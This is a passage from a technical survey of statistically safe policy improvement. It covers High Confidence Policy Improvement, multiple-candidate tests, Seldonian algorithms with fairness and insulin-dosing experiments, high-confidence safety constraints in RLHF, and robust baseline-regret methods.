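where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the candidate is bad and 0 otherwise.

The argument doesn't depend on how step 2 works. The candidate could come from any learning algorithm or an expert's guess, and a poor search reduces only the power. The guarantee does require the user to test only once, so it doesn't cover a user who gets *No Solution Found* and then tries another candidate on the same test set.

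### Looking for a candidate that can pass

An ordinary learning algorithm proposes the policy with the highest estimated performance, but that policy may have little chance of passing the test. Suppose the standard is 0.50. Policy A has an estimated performance of 0.70 but differs so much from the baseline that its lower bound will probably be about 0.45. Policy B has an estimated performance of 0.60 and a likely lower bound of 0.52. Proposing A will probably lead to *No Solution Found*, while B will probably pass.

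Thomas and colleagues therefore predict the result of the test during the search. For the t-test, the predicted bound is

$$\hat L(\pi) = \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} ,$$

where $\bar X$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the importance-weighted returns in the training set, $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution, and $m$ is the number of trajectories in the test set. The test set is four times as large as the training set, so the predicted margin is about half of what the training set alone would give. Each policy then receives the score

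$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} \hat\rho(\pi) & \text{if } \hat L(\pi) \ge \rho_- ,\\ \hat L(\pi) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat\rho(\pi)$ is its estimated performance. The score ranks policies that should pass by how well they should perform, and the rest by how close they should come to passing. In the experiments, a general-purpose optimiser searched for the policy with the highest score. This takes a lot of computation, especially with the bootstrap, which has to resample the data afresh for every policy it scores.

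### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

With a small training set, the search tends to overfit by picking a policy that gives large importance weights to a few lucky runs. The test prevents a false acceptance, but the user gets *No Solution Found* when a more modest candidate might have passed.

Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing only mixtures of the baseline and a proposal, as in conservative policy iteration. They use the data to choose the proposal's share $\alpha$, whereas conservative policy iteration uses a theorem. If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7.

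The mixture also limits the importance weights. If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.2 and the proposal always takes it, a run with ten such steps has a weight of almost 10 million under the proposal. Under a mixture with $\alpha = 0.1$, the same run has a weight of about 29, so one lucky run has much less influence on the estimate.

But if $\alpha$ is too small, the search can't reach the best policies. The algorithm chooses $\alpha$ by *cross-validation*, a standard method that tests each value on data left out of the search. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts. For each value of $\alpha$, it searches for the best mixture using all parts but one, scores the result on the remaining part, and repeats this for every part. It then takes the $\alpha$ with the highest average score and searches again using the whole training set. A policy that scored well because of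 a few lucky runs usually does badly on the part left out, so the algorithm chooses a smaller $\alpha$ when larger values overfit. None of this uses the test set, so the guarantee still holds.

### Results with 900, 400 and 50 trajectories

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on Mountain Car, a simulated hill-climbing task, with 100 trials at each sample size. With the exact bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories, but it found improvements when given 900, using 180 for the search and 720 for the test. Cross-validation reduced the requirement to 400. With the bootstrap, the algorithm found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories, using 10 for the search and 40 for the test. With 5,000 trajectories, all three kinds of bound led to an optimal policy.

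In a small gridworld, Thomas found that cross-validation can also hurt slightly. With 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy. With 700, every version improved it, but cross-validation made the bootstrap's results slightly worse while greatly helping the exact bound. Thomas suggests that the bootstrap version was no longer overfitting, so the limit on $\alpha$ only excluded good policies.

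The Mountain Car error rates of under 0.6 per cent, against an allowed 5 per cent, come from a version that runs the algorithm repeatedly and reuses test data. They are weak evidence that the test rejects bad policies, because the starting policies left plenty of room for improvement. Many candidates were probably good, and accepting a good candidate is never an error. A harder check would start from a baseline that no candidate can beat.

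Thomas later renamed the method "safe policy improvement" because the original name wrongly implied that it guarantees an improvement. The method may return no policy, however poor the baseline is. Conservative policy iteration has a stronger guarantee. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, the algorithm will, with high probability, improve it.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a simulated self-driving car in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*. They used a learning algorithm based on PPO to produce a candidate from one third of the recorded runs, then a bootstrap test on the other two thirds to decide, at 90 per cent confidence, whether to accept it. The final return was 44.7 per cent higher than with PPO alone when a truck suddenly cut in, and 108.2 per cent higher when the car ahead braked hard.

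Hu and colleagues describe this as guaranteed steady improvement, which is too strong. The bootstrap is approximate, and even an exact test at this level could pass a bad candidate 10 per cent of the time. They also compare the candidate's lower bound with a simple estimate of the current policy's performance, without allowing for error in that estimate. They scale returns to between −1 and 1, and negative returns can make bootstrap bounds overconfident, as they did in Mountain Car.

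### The price in power

Testing on four fifths of the data makes the margin about 12 per cent wider than testing on all of it would. A greater drawback is that the algorithm tests only one candidate, which it chose using just a fifth of the data. If that candidate fails, the user gets *No Solution Found*, even if the second choice would have passed.

Suppose one of five candidates truly beats the standard by two standard errors and the others fall short. A single test at $\delta = 0.05$ passes the good candidate 64 per cent of the time. If the algorithm can't tell the five apart from the training data, it picks the good one only one time in five, so its power is 13 per cent. Testing all five with a Bonferroni correction passes the good one 37 per cent of the time. But if the algorithm picks the good candidate four times in five, a single test has a power of 51 per cent and is the better choice.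 The two approaches break even when the algorithm picks the good candidate about 58 per cent of the time, so testing several candidates helps most when the training data are noisy.

### Testing several candidates

In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) test several candidates in each round of learning. They train one on the whole training set and the others on random resamples of it, so that the candidates differ. They then deploy every candidate that passes and divide the next round's runs equally among them.

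Using several different policies at once also produces more useful data. Runs from one policy give tight bounds mainly for similar policies, so a system that uses one policy at a time tends to approve policies similar to it. With runs from several different policies, the precision of the bounds varies less across future candidates.

In a gridworld with 40 runs per round, the method confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, while a version that tested one candidate took 22, or 240 more runs. The method succeeded in all 50 trials, and the single-candidate version failed in five. Total return during learning was 5 per cent higher in Mountain Car and 3 per cent higher in another control task. Observed error rates stayed well below 5 per cent.

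However, the correction that Cohen and colleagues use, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad policies among those accepted. If 19 good policies and one bad one passed in every round, the rate would be 5 per cent and within the limit, although the system would use a bad policy in every round. Since the policies share the runs equally, only about one run in twenty would follow a bad policy. A website could accept that, but the procedure is a poor fit for a hospital that must choose one treatment policy and keep it. The standard is also lenient because it is a lower confidence bound on the current policies' performance, so a candidate slightly worse than the current policies can pass without counting as an error.

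In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) keep the stricter limit on the chance of any false acceptance. They study policies that treat everyone whose score, such as a medical risk score, reaches a cutoff. They estimate the gain over the baseline directly, so users don't have to supply the baseline's performance as a fixed number. The algorithm uses one fifth of the data to select the cutoffs to test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds others with larger estimated gains as long as the whole set still looks likely to pass.

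Policies with nearby cutoffs treat almost the same people, so the errors in their estimated gains rise and fall together. The correction by Cho and colleagues simulates these linked errors to find a margin that covers all the tested cutoffs at once. This margin is narrower than the Bonferroni margin, which doesn't account for the link.

At an allowed error of 5 per cent, the method passed its test more than twice as often as the t-test version of High Confidence Policy Improvement on two artificial datasets. On data from a French trial of job-search counselling, it passed 50 per cent more often. Much of the gain came from its lower-variance doubly robust estimate, since a variant that tested only one cutoff achieved similar increases. Testing several cutoffs helped most on a dataset where the treatment had no effect on most people. The artificial datasets also favoured the new method, because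 its outcome model had exactly the right form for them.

Cho and colleagues also ran the harder check, in which the treatment did slight harm on average at every score and the baseline treated nobody, so any change of cutoff was a mistake. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a safety test, led to a false acceptance more than 80 per cent of the time. Their own methods and both versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement stayed within the allowed error rate. This result is better evidence for testing on fresh data than the low error rates in Mountain Car.

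### Keeping the baseline where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) produces more cautious candidates by letting the learner abstain from some decisions. The algorithm uses half of the training data to find the policy with the best estimated results and others that score nearly as well. It pairs each of these others with the best policy to form a candidate that abstains when the two disagree about whether to treat a person. It then uses the other half of the training data to choose among the candidates. Abstaining earns the average result of treating and not treating, plus a small bonus, so a larger bonus produces more abstentions. The final policy follows the baseline wherever the learner abstained.

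Mixing moves every decision partway back to the baseline, whereas abstention uses the baseline for doubtful decisions and leaves the clear ones unchanged. Abstention also makes the test more precise, because people whom both policies would treat the same way add nothing to the estimated difference.

Sawarni and colleagues used five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20, to produce five candidates. They tested the candidates in order of increasing bonus and returned the first to pass. Each test used an error probability of $\delta/5$. In more than 2,000 repetitions on artificial data, the error rate stayed at or below 0.05. With 1,000 or more observations, the method found improvements more often than High Confidence Policy Improvement did, and its accepted policies gained more on average.

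With 500 observations or fewer, plain optimisation, which picks the policy with the best estimated results and puts only that policy through the same safety test, did better than the abstention method. A likely reason is that the abstention method splits an already small training set in half, and its Bonferroni correction raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.33 standard errors.

### Candidates fixed in advance

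If the user has a short list of candidates before seeing the data, no search is needed and all the data can go to the tests. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. On school mathematics problems, the winning score kept rising with $N$, but the share of correct answers could peak and then fall.

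Schweisthal and colleagues compute lower bounds on the improvement that hold for every $N$ on the list at once. They choose the $N$ with the highest bound, or keep $N = 1$ if no bound is positive. In a test with a strong model and a weak scoring program, this rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the $N$ with the highest estimated accuracy.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) uses a fixed list of policies for medical decisions. The method tests each policy once for how often its set of possible diagnoses contains the right one, and once per patient group for harmful actions in severe cases. Ten policies and four groups require 50 tests, so a total error probability of 0.05 allows 0.001 per test.

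The correction requires fewer extra cases than one might expect. To show that harmful actions occur in fewer than 1 per cent of severe cases, a single test at the 0.05 level needs 299 severe cases with no harmful action. At the 0.001 level it needs 688, or 2.3 times as many. But the list of candidates must stay fixed. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* warns that adding candidates after seeing some fail requires a new argument for the guarantee.

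### Large samples and single decisions

Many of these guarantees are only *asymptotic*, meaning the error rate is certain to approach the stated limit only as the sample grows. This applies to the methods of Cho and colleagues and Schweisthal and colleagues, the safety test of Sawarni and colleagues, and the t-test that Cohen and colleagues use. It also applies to High Confidence Policy Improvement with the t-test or the bootstrap, including the version that found improvements from 50 trajectories. The exact bound needed 400 or 900 trajectories, but its guarantee holds at any sample size.

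The cutoff, abstention, best-of-N and medical methods also deal with single decisions, each with one person, one choice and one outcome. They therefore avoid the huge importance weights of long runs, which may make the normal approximation need far more data. So the doubled pass rates on single decisions are little evidence about a treatment that doctors adjust every day for weeks.

High Confidence Policy Improvement and the method of Cohen and colleagues handle sequences. So does *StepCOPS* (2026), a way of choosing among language-model policies. It fixes $K$ candidates and their scoring rules before using the test trajectories, and allows each an error probability of $\delta/K$. Its bounds are valid at any sample size, but they apply to a low quantile of the scores, such as the score that 90 per cent of runs exceed, instead of the average. A finite-sample guarantee on average performance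 over a sequence still requires the exact bound from 2015, or a similar one, and larger datasets.

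## Seldonian algorithms: guarantees against behaviour the user defines as undesirable

The tests described so far protect only the policy's average return. A treatment policy can pass such a test and still cause more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar if better results at other times offset them in the reward. Seldonian algorithms let the user define unacceptable behaviour separately from the reward and limit the chance of adopting a solution that produces it.

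Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) introduced the framework in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. A fuller version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, appeared in the journal *Science* in 2019. The user writes one or more functions $g_i$ of a solution $\theta$, which may be a policy or, for example, a formula that predicts grades. A value of $g_i(\theta)$ at or below zero means that the solution is acceptable. The user also sets an error probability $\delta_i$ for each function. An algorithm $a$ is *Seldonian* if, for every $i$,

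$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i .$$

As before, the probability is over the data $D$, and *No Solution Found* counts as acceptable. Within these limits, the algorithm searches for a solution that scores well on its main objective, such as return or prediction accuracy. High Confidence Policy Improvement is the special case with one function, $g(\pi) = \rho_- - \rho(\pi)$.

Each limit has its own guarantee, so with three limits at 5 per cent each, the definition alone permits up to a 15 per cent chance of breaking at least one. If an algorithm tests a single candidate and returns it only if it passes every test, the overall chance is at most 5 per cent, because a candidate that breaks a limit would have to pass that limit's own test by mistake.

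The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov's laws of robotics require certainty, for instance that a robot never harms a person. Thomas and colleagues point out that this requirement makes the laws fail in Seldon's universe, and that Seldon's work would probably have needed limits on probabilities instead.

### Why the designer should carry the burden

In ordinary machine learning, a user has two main ways to prevent a behaviour. One is to exclude harmful solutions from the search, but nobody knows which settings of a large neural network would make a robot injure someone. The other is to subtract a penalty for the behaviour from the objective, which requires choosing the penalty's weight.

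An example from the *Science* paper shows how hard this can be even when fitting a straight line. A company predicts applicants' aptitude from a résumé score, which equals aptitude plus random noise. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the groups are the same size. The best straight-line fit predicts that aptitude is two thirds of the score, so its predictions average 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B. It therefore underrates group A by a third of a point on average and overrates group B by the same amount.

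The gap of 0.67 arises because the line minimises squared error, which pulls every prediction towards the overall average when scores are noisy. A personnel manager could easily blame something else, but the fit never uses the applicants' group, the groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and more data doesn't help.

A penalty on the gap can fix this, but only with the right weight. Thomas and colleagues found that a weight of about 4.9 reduces the average gap to 0.1, but finding it took far more data than a user would normally have. Even with that weight, a small sample can produce a line that looks fair on the sample but is unfair to new applicants. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user instead specifies the largest acceptable gap, in the same units as the predictions, and the algorithm uses the data to check whether a solution meets that limit.

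Thomas and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's designer should be responsible for ensuring good behaviour, because users are often experts in medicine or education but not in statistics. The designer then has to build an algorithm that works for definitions of bad behaviour the designer has never seen, and give users a simple way to enter them. *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst website by the same research group, describes two ways to enter a definition. The user can type a formula, or mark records of past runs in which something bad happened, which requires recognising bad outcomes but not knowing what causes them. A marked run scores −1 and any other run 0, and the algorithm limits the chance of choosing a policy that lowers the average score.

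Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar method for control tasks. In their example, a cart balancing a pole must pass under an obstacle without dropping the pole, hitting the obstacle or leaving the track. For each requirement, the user supplies only a signal that is 1 when the system violates it and 0 otherwise, and a limit on the signal's expected total. If a run ends at the first violation, this expected total is the probability of failure, with later failures given less weight.

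### Building a bound from its parts

Some definitions of bad behaviour are simple averages, so the algorithm can apply the usual confidence bounds directly. Others combine several quantities, so the algorithm has to bound each one and then find the worst value their combination could take within those bounds.

Suppose a university classifies applicants by whether they will earn good grades. A false negative is a student who would earn good grades but whom the classifier rejects. The university wants the false negative rates for men and women, $F_m$ and $F_w$, to differ by at most 0.1, so it enters

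$$g(\theta) = |F_m - F_w| - 0.1 .$$

The test data contain 2,000 men and 2,000 women who did earn good grades. The classifier wrongly rejects 20 per cent of these men and 16 per cent of these women. With $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm needs an upper and a lower bound on each rate, and it can give each of the four an error probability of 0.0125. The Chernoff–Hoeffding margin is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.0125)}{2 \times 2000}} \approx 0.033 .$$

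So $F_m$ lies between 0.167 and 0.233, and $F_w$ between 0.127 and 0.193. All four bounds hold together with probability at least 0.95. The largest gap they allow is $0.233 - 0.127 = 0.106$, which exceeds 0.1, so the algorithm returns *No Solution Found* although the measured gap is only 0.04. With 3,000 men and 3,000 women and the same rates, the margin would be 0.027 and the largest gap 0.094, so the classifier would pass.

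The same method works for ratios, which usually have no unbiased estimate. Suppose a classifier accepts between 55 and 61 per cent of men and between 50 and 56 per cent of women. The lowest possible ratio between the two rates is $0.50/0.61 \approx 0.82$, so the classifier meets a requirement that neither group's acceptance rate fall below 80 per cent of the other's.

Bounding the parts separately is conservative because it assumes both estimates are off by the full margin in the least favourable directions. An algorithm can be less conservative when the quantity is a plain difference between two averages. The regression algorithm in the *Science* paper pairs each person in one group with a person in the other, subtracts their prediction errors, and bounds the average difference.

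Whether a solution can pass often depends on the size of the smallest group. If the university had records of only 200 women with good grades, the margin for their rate alone would be 0.105, wider than the gap the university allows.

### Exact and approximate guarantees

Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "Seldonian" for algorithms whose guarantee doesn't rest on false assumptions. A *quasi-Seldonian* algorithm uses an approximation such as the t-test or the bootstrap. The distinction matches the earlier one between safe and semi-safe methods. Thomas and colleagues add that a designer shouldn't classify an algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it is only for normally distributed data if users will apply it to other data.

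The normal approximation needs much less data. In the example with 2,000 men and 2,000 women, it gives an upper bound of 0.078 on the gap, so the classifier would pass. For the résumé problem with a limit of 0.1 on the gap, Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials at each sample size. The version with the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half the trials, and it never returned one that broke the limit. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its error rate stayed below the permitted 5 per cent. The t-test failed earlier on rare, enormous losses, but that is less of a concern here because prediction errors have a limited range.

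### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the methods on records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. Each method used nine entrance exam scores to predict a student's average grade in the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The user-defined harm was a difference of more than 0.05 between the average prediction errors for women and men, and $\delta$ was set to 0.05.

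Linear regression underpredicted women's grades relative to men's by 0.28 grade points. A neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each produced a gap of 0.27. Three versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, with slightly larger squared errors. Penalising the gap left it at 0.26 with one weight and reduced it to 0.04 with a weight ten times as large, so the result depends heavily on a weight that the user would have to guess.

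Thomas and colleagues trained each method on all students but one, predicted the remaining student's grade, and repeated this for every student. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a solution every time. However, any two of these training sets are almost identical, so the 43,303 runs are closer to one trial than to thousands. They show that the algorithms can meet the limit on real data, but provide little evidence of how often the algorithms would fail.

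A second experiment was a better test of the error rate. The task was now to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness from the research literature.

| Definition | Comparison between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares predicted to do well | At least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares | At most 0.15 |
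| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | At most 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | At most 0.20 |
| Equalised odds | Differences in both error rates | At most 0.35 |

For equalised odds, the tutorial site Seldonian ML adds the two differences together. Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets at each of many sizes and tested the resulting classifiers on students outside those sets. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5 per cent of trials for every fairness definition and training-set size. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke at least one limit too often. With small training sets, they did so even for the definitions they were designed to enforce.

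The comparison is somewhat unfair to those two methods on the other definitions. Fairlearn, for example, had to use equalised odds as a substitute for three of the five. The two methods' failures on their own definitions are stronger evidence, because they show that enforcing fairness on the training data doesn't ensure it for new students. The Seldonian methods' reliability came with lower accuracy in some cases and more refusals to return a solution when data were scarce. With enough data, they nearly always returned a solution, and it was about as accurate as those of the best alternatives.

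### Adjusting insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A common formula for the dose is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR},$$

where $CF$ and $CR$ are numbers that a doctor must set for each patient. With a target of 108, a blood sugar of 168 and a meal of 60 grams, the settings $CF = 12.5$ and $CR = 10$ give 10.8 units. The settings $CF = 10$ and $CR = 8.5$ give 13.1 units, and for the simulated patient in the *Science* paper they frequently caused low blood sugar.

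That patient came from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. In the experiment, a doctor proposes a range for each setting, and each day the patient uses a pair of settings chosen at random from these ranges. The algorithm considers 27 narrower combinations of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The pair stays the same all day, so each day involves only one choice and requires no product of importance weights. To estimate how a narrower combination would perform, the algorithm can essentially average the results from the days when the settings fell inside it, which is about 45 days out of 180.

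The reward penalised all departures from the target and counted low blood sugar twice as heavily as high. A separate user-defined limit required that the new range not increase a score for low blood sugar alone. After reversing this score so that higher was better, the algorithm computed an upper bound for the doctor's original range and a lower bound for each of the 27 candidates. It divided $\delta = 0.05$ among these 28 bounds. It then chose the passing candidate with the highest estimated return.

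In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after one month of data, and always did after about five. It never chose a range that increased low blood sugar. An ordinary algorithm that picked the range with the highest estimated return often chose such a range when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. A penalty can't prevent this mistake, because the algorithm has only a noisy estimate of the penalty.

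The guarantee required little extra data here. The ordinary algorithm's error rate fell to about 5 per cent at roughly 75 days of data, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same point. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm used a rough model of the patient to reduce the noise in its estimates. Without the model, its error rate was higher but still well below 5 per cent.

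The starting range included dangerous settings, so many of the 27 candidates were real improvements and errors were less likely, as in Mountain Car. But some candidates were harmful, as the ordinary algorithm's mistakes show, and the test kept them out. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as a treatment ready for patients. Its most useful feature for medicine may be that the guarantee concerns one person, since a treatment that helps a population on average can still leave some patients worse off.

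### Language models and a learned measure of harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a *cost model* on separate comparisons of harm. It then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

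Safe RLHF gives no bound on the chance that the trained model breaks the limit. HC-RLHF, the new method, adds one by testing the trained model on prompts kept out of training. If $C(x,y)$ is the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\tau$ is the limit, then

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau .$$

A t-test computes an upper bound on $g$, and the method returns the model only if the bound is at most zero.

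To improve the chance of passing, training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau, \qquad K = \frac{4\,t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2\,t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in one training step, $n$ is the number in the safety test, and each $t$ comes from Student's t distribution. The factors 4 and 2 are settings that worked well in practice. They affect how often a model passes, but not the guarantee.

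Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To check the error rate, they trained the smallest one 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with $\delta = 0.1$. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 independent trials show only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. There was no bad model for the test to reject, so the result reflects the cautious training more than the test.

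A second experiment tested a model with 3 billion parameters under five increasingly strict limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Models trained with HC-RLHF met all five, while those trained with Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. This is suggestive at best, because there was only one training run for each method and limit.

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with the rest tied. Two equally harmless models would produce a difference at least that large about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence for an improvement in harmlessness is weaker than the evidence for helpfulness.

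The guarantee covers the cost model's score, which can differ from harm in several ways. The cost model learns from comparisons, under the assumption that people judge answer $y$ more harmful than $y'$ with a probability that depends only on $C(x,y) - C(x,y')$. Adding 5 to every cost would leave these differences unchanged, so the comparisons alone don't determine which score separates acceptable from unacceptable answers. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, which makes a limit of zero hard to interpret.

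The limit also applies to the average cost, which can be low even if a few answers are very harmful, just as an average return can be high despite a rare disaster. More data would solve neither problem, nor would it reveal errors in the cost model. Training pushes the language model towards answers that the cost model scores as harmless, including harmful ones that it scores wrongly. The safety test uses new prompts but the same cost model, so it repeats the errors. A more direct test would be to have people judge a random sample of the final answers, giving only a yes or a no for each.

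### Certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify the data that a policy learns from, basing their guarantee on yes-or-no judgments. Their method is for users who can't write down a cost for every action but can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole run broke a limit.

A model trained on the comparisons scores every recorded trajectory for safety. The method first tests a selection containing the 15 per cent that score safest, then tests larger shares. Each test uses 200 trajectories drawn at random from the records and labelled by whether they broke the limit. The user sets the largest acceptable share of unsafe trajectories, $\alpha$, and the error probability, $\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, if 30 of the labelled trajectories fall within the first selection, it passes only if at most four of them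 are unsafe.

The method tests the selections in a fixed order, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unacceptable selection only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes by mistake, so it doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. The test is exact for any distribution of data. A policy then learns to imitate the certified trajectories.

The resulting policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 of 15 simulated control tasks. Imitating only the trajectories known to be safe did equally well but required a label on every trajectory. The method issued a certificate on only four tasks. On the others, it used a cautious selection and reported the result as uncertified.

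A certificate for the data doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well under the 25 per cent limit, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. To certify the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming ran them and computed upper bounds on their expected cost. On ten of the 15 tasks, the policies passed with every random seed. These bounds are stronger evidence about a policy, but computing them requires running it, which the user may have wanted to avoid.

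The results also show that a certificate can be misleading when the method rarely issues one. In repeated draws of the 200 labels, the method certified an unacceptable selection less than 10 per cent of the time on every task, as guaranteed. But on one task it issued a certificate in fewer than 1 per cent of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting any certificate with an estimate of how often the method would issue one. Dividing $\delta$ by that rate gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are wrong. For example, if the method certifies half the time, at most 20 per cent of its certificates are wrong.

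### Choosing limits that can be met

A Seldonian guarantee is only as good as the user's choice of $g$. Thomas and colleagues say that the framework doesn't cover harmful behaviour the user never considered. Even a sensible definition can miss something obvious. If the predicted grades are a full point too high for half of the women and a full point too low for the other half, the average error for women is zero, so a limit on average error doesn't detect the problem.

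Seldonian algorithms require the user to define harm, but so does every other method. A user who adds a penalty has to define the same quantity and also guess its weight. That is a good reason to prefer $g$ to a penalty, but it doesn't settle who chooses the definition. UMass Amherst describes the goal as making algorithms obedient. The user who defines $g$ is usually a university, company or hospital, and the applicants or patients might have chosen another definition.

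Refusals are a practical difficulty, and they become more common as the user adds limits. Berducci and Grosu note that a realistic self-driving car may have to meet more than 200 requirements. If a good candidate has a 99 per cent chance of passing each of 200 independent tests, it has only a 13 per cent chance of passing them all.

Thomas and colleagues reply that a lack of data doesn't justify using a method with no guarantee. Tighter inequalities and better searches can reduce refusals, and the user can usually keep the existing system in the meantime. They concede that the framework may not suit cases where a new decision is unavoidable. Keeping the existing system can also be harmful. In the insulin experiment, a refusal would have left the patient with a range that included dangerous settings. This would not have violated the formal guarantee, which defines *No Solution Found* as acceptable.

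Some limits can't be satisfied together, however much data the user collects. In the résumé example, the groups' true aptitudes differ by 2 points on average, so the average errors must differ by 2 if the average predictions are equal, and the average predictions must differ by 2 if the average errors are equal. No algorithm can keep both differences below 0.1.

When the limits conflict, a Seldonian algorithm will very probably return no solution, which is better than always returning its best compromise. However, it may also return no solution because the sample is too small. Haroon and Fleming's method can help the user tell these cases apart, because the user can estimate from the labels already collected how the chance of a certificate would change with more. If even the best selection is too unsafe, that chance stays at or below $\delta$ however many labels the user adds. For other Seldonian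 algorithms, the simplest check is whether they still return no solution as the data grow.

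## Baseline bootstrapping: keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

The safety tests described so far accept or reject a whole policy. Suppose a website's logs show how to choose better advertisements for most visitors but contain very little about a few kinds of visitor. A policy that changes everything may fail its test because of those few, and the website then keeps its old behaviour for everyone. Baseline bootstrapping instead decides state by state. The new policy departs from the baseline where data are plentiful and copies it where they are thin. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)

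These methods estimate a model of the environment by counting. If the system took an action 200 times in some state and moved to a particular next state 50 of those times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25. The count pools all visits to a state, regardless of what happened before them, so these methods require the Markov property.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

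An estimate from a few visits can be far off. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore consider every environment that fits the data. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and let $|S|$ and $|A|$ be the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probabilities $P$ and the estimates $\hat P$ satisfy

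$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

for every state and action at once. With 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 1.58 after 20 visits and 0.22 after 1,000. Two distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so 20 visits rule out very little.

Call the set of environments within these limits $\Xi$. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline $\pi_b$:

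$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M \in \Xi}\; \big[\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_b, M)\big].$$

The baseline scores 0, so the maximum is never negative. If the true environment is in $\Xi$, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the baseline.

The formula compares both policies in the same environment, which can determine whether a better policy is accepted. In a simple version of an example from the paper, the baseline earns 0 in a first state where a better action earns 1. Both actions lead to a second state, where the return is either −10 or 10 and the data don't show which. The better policy earns −9 or 11 in total and the baseline −10 or 10, so the gain is 1 either way. A test that compares the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case would compare −9 with 10 and reject the better policy.

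The best policy by this criterion may have to choose its actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in one possible environment and nothing in another, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average gain of 0.5 in either environment.

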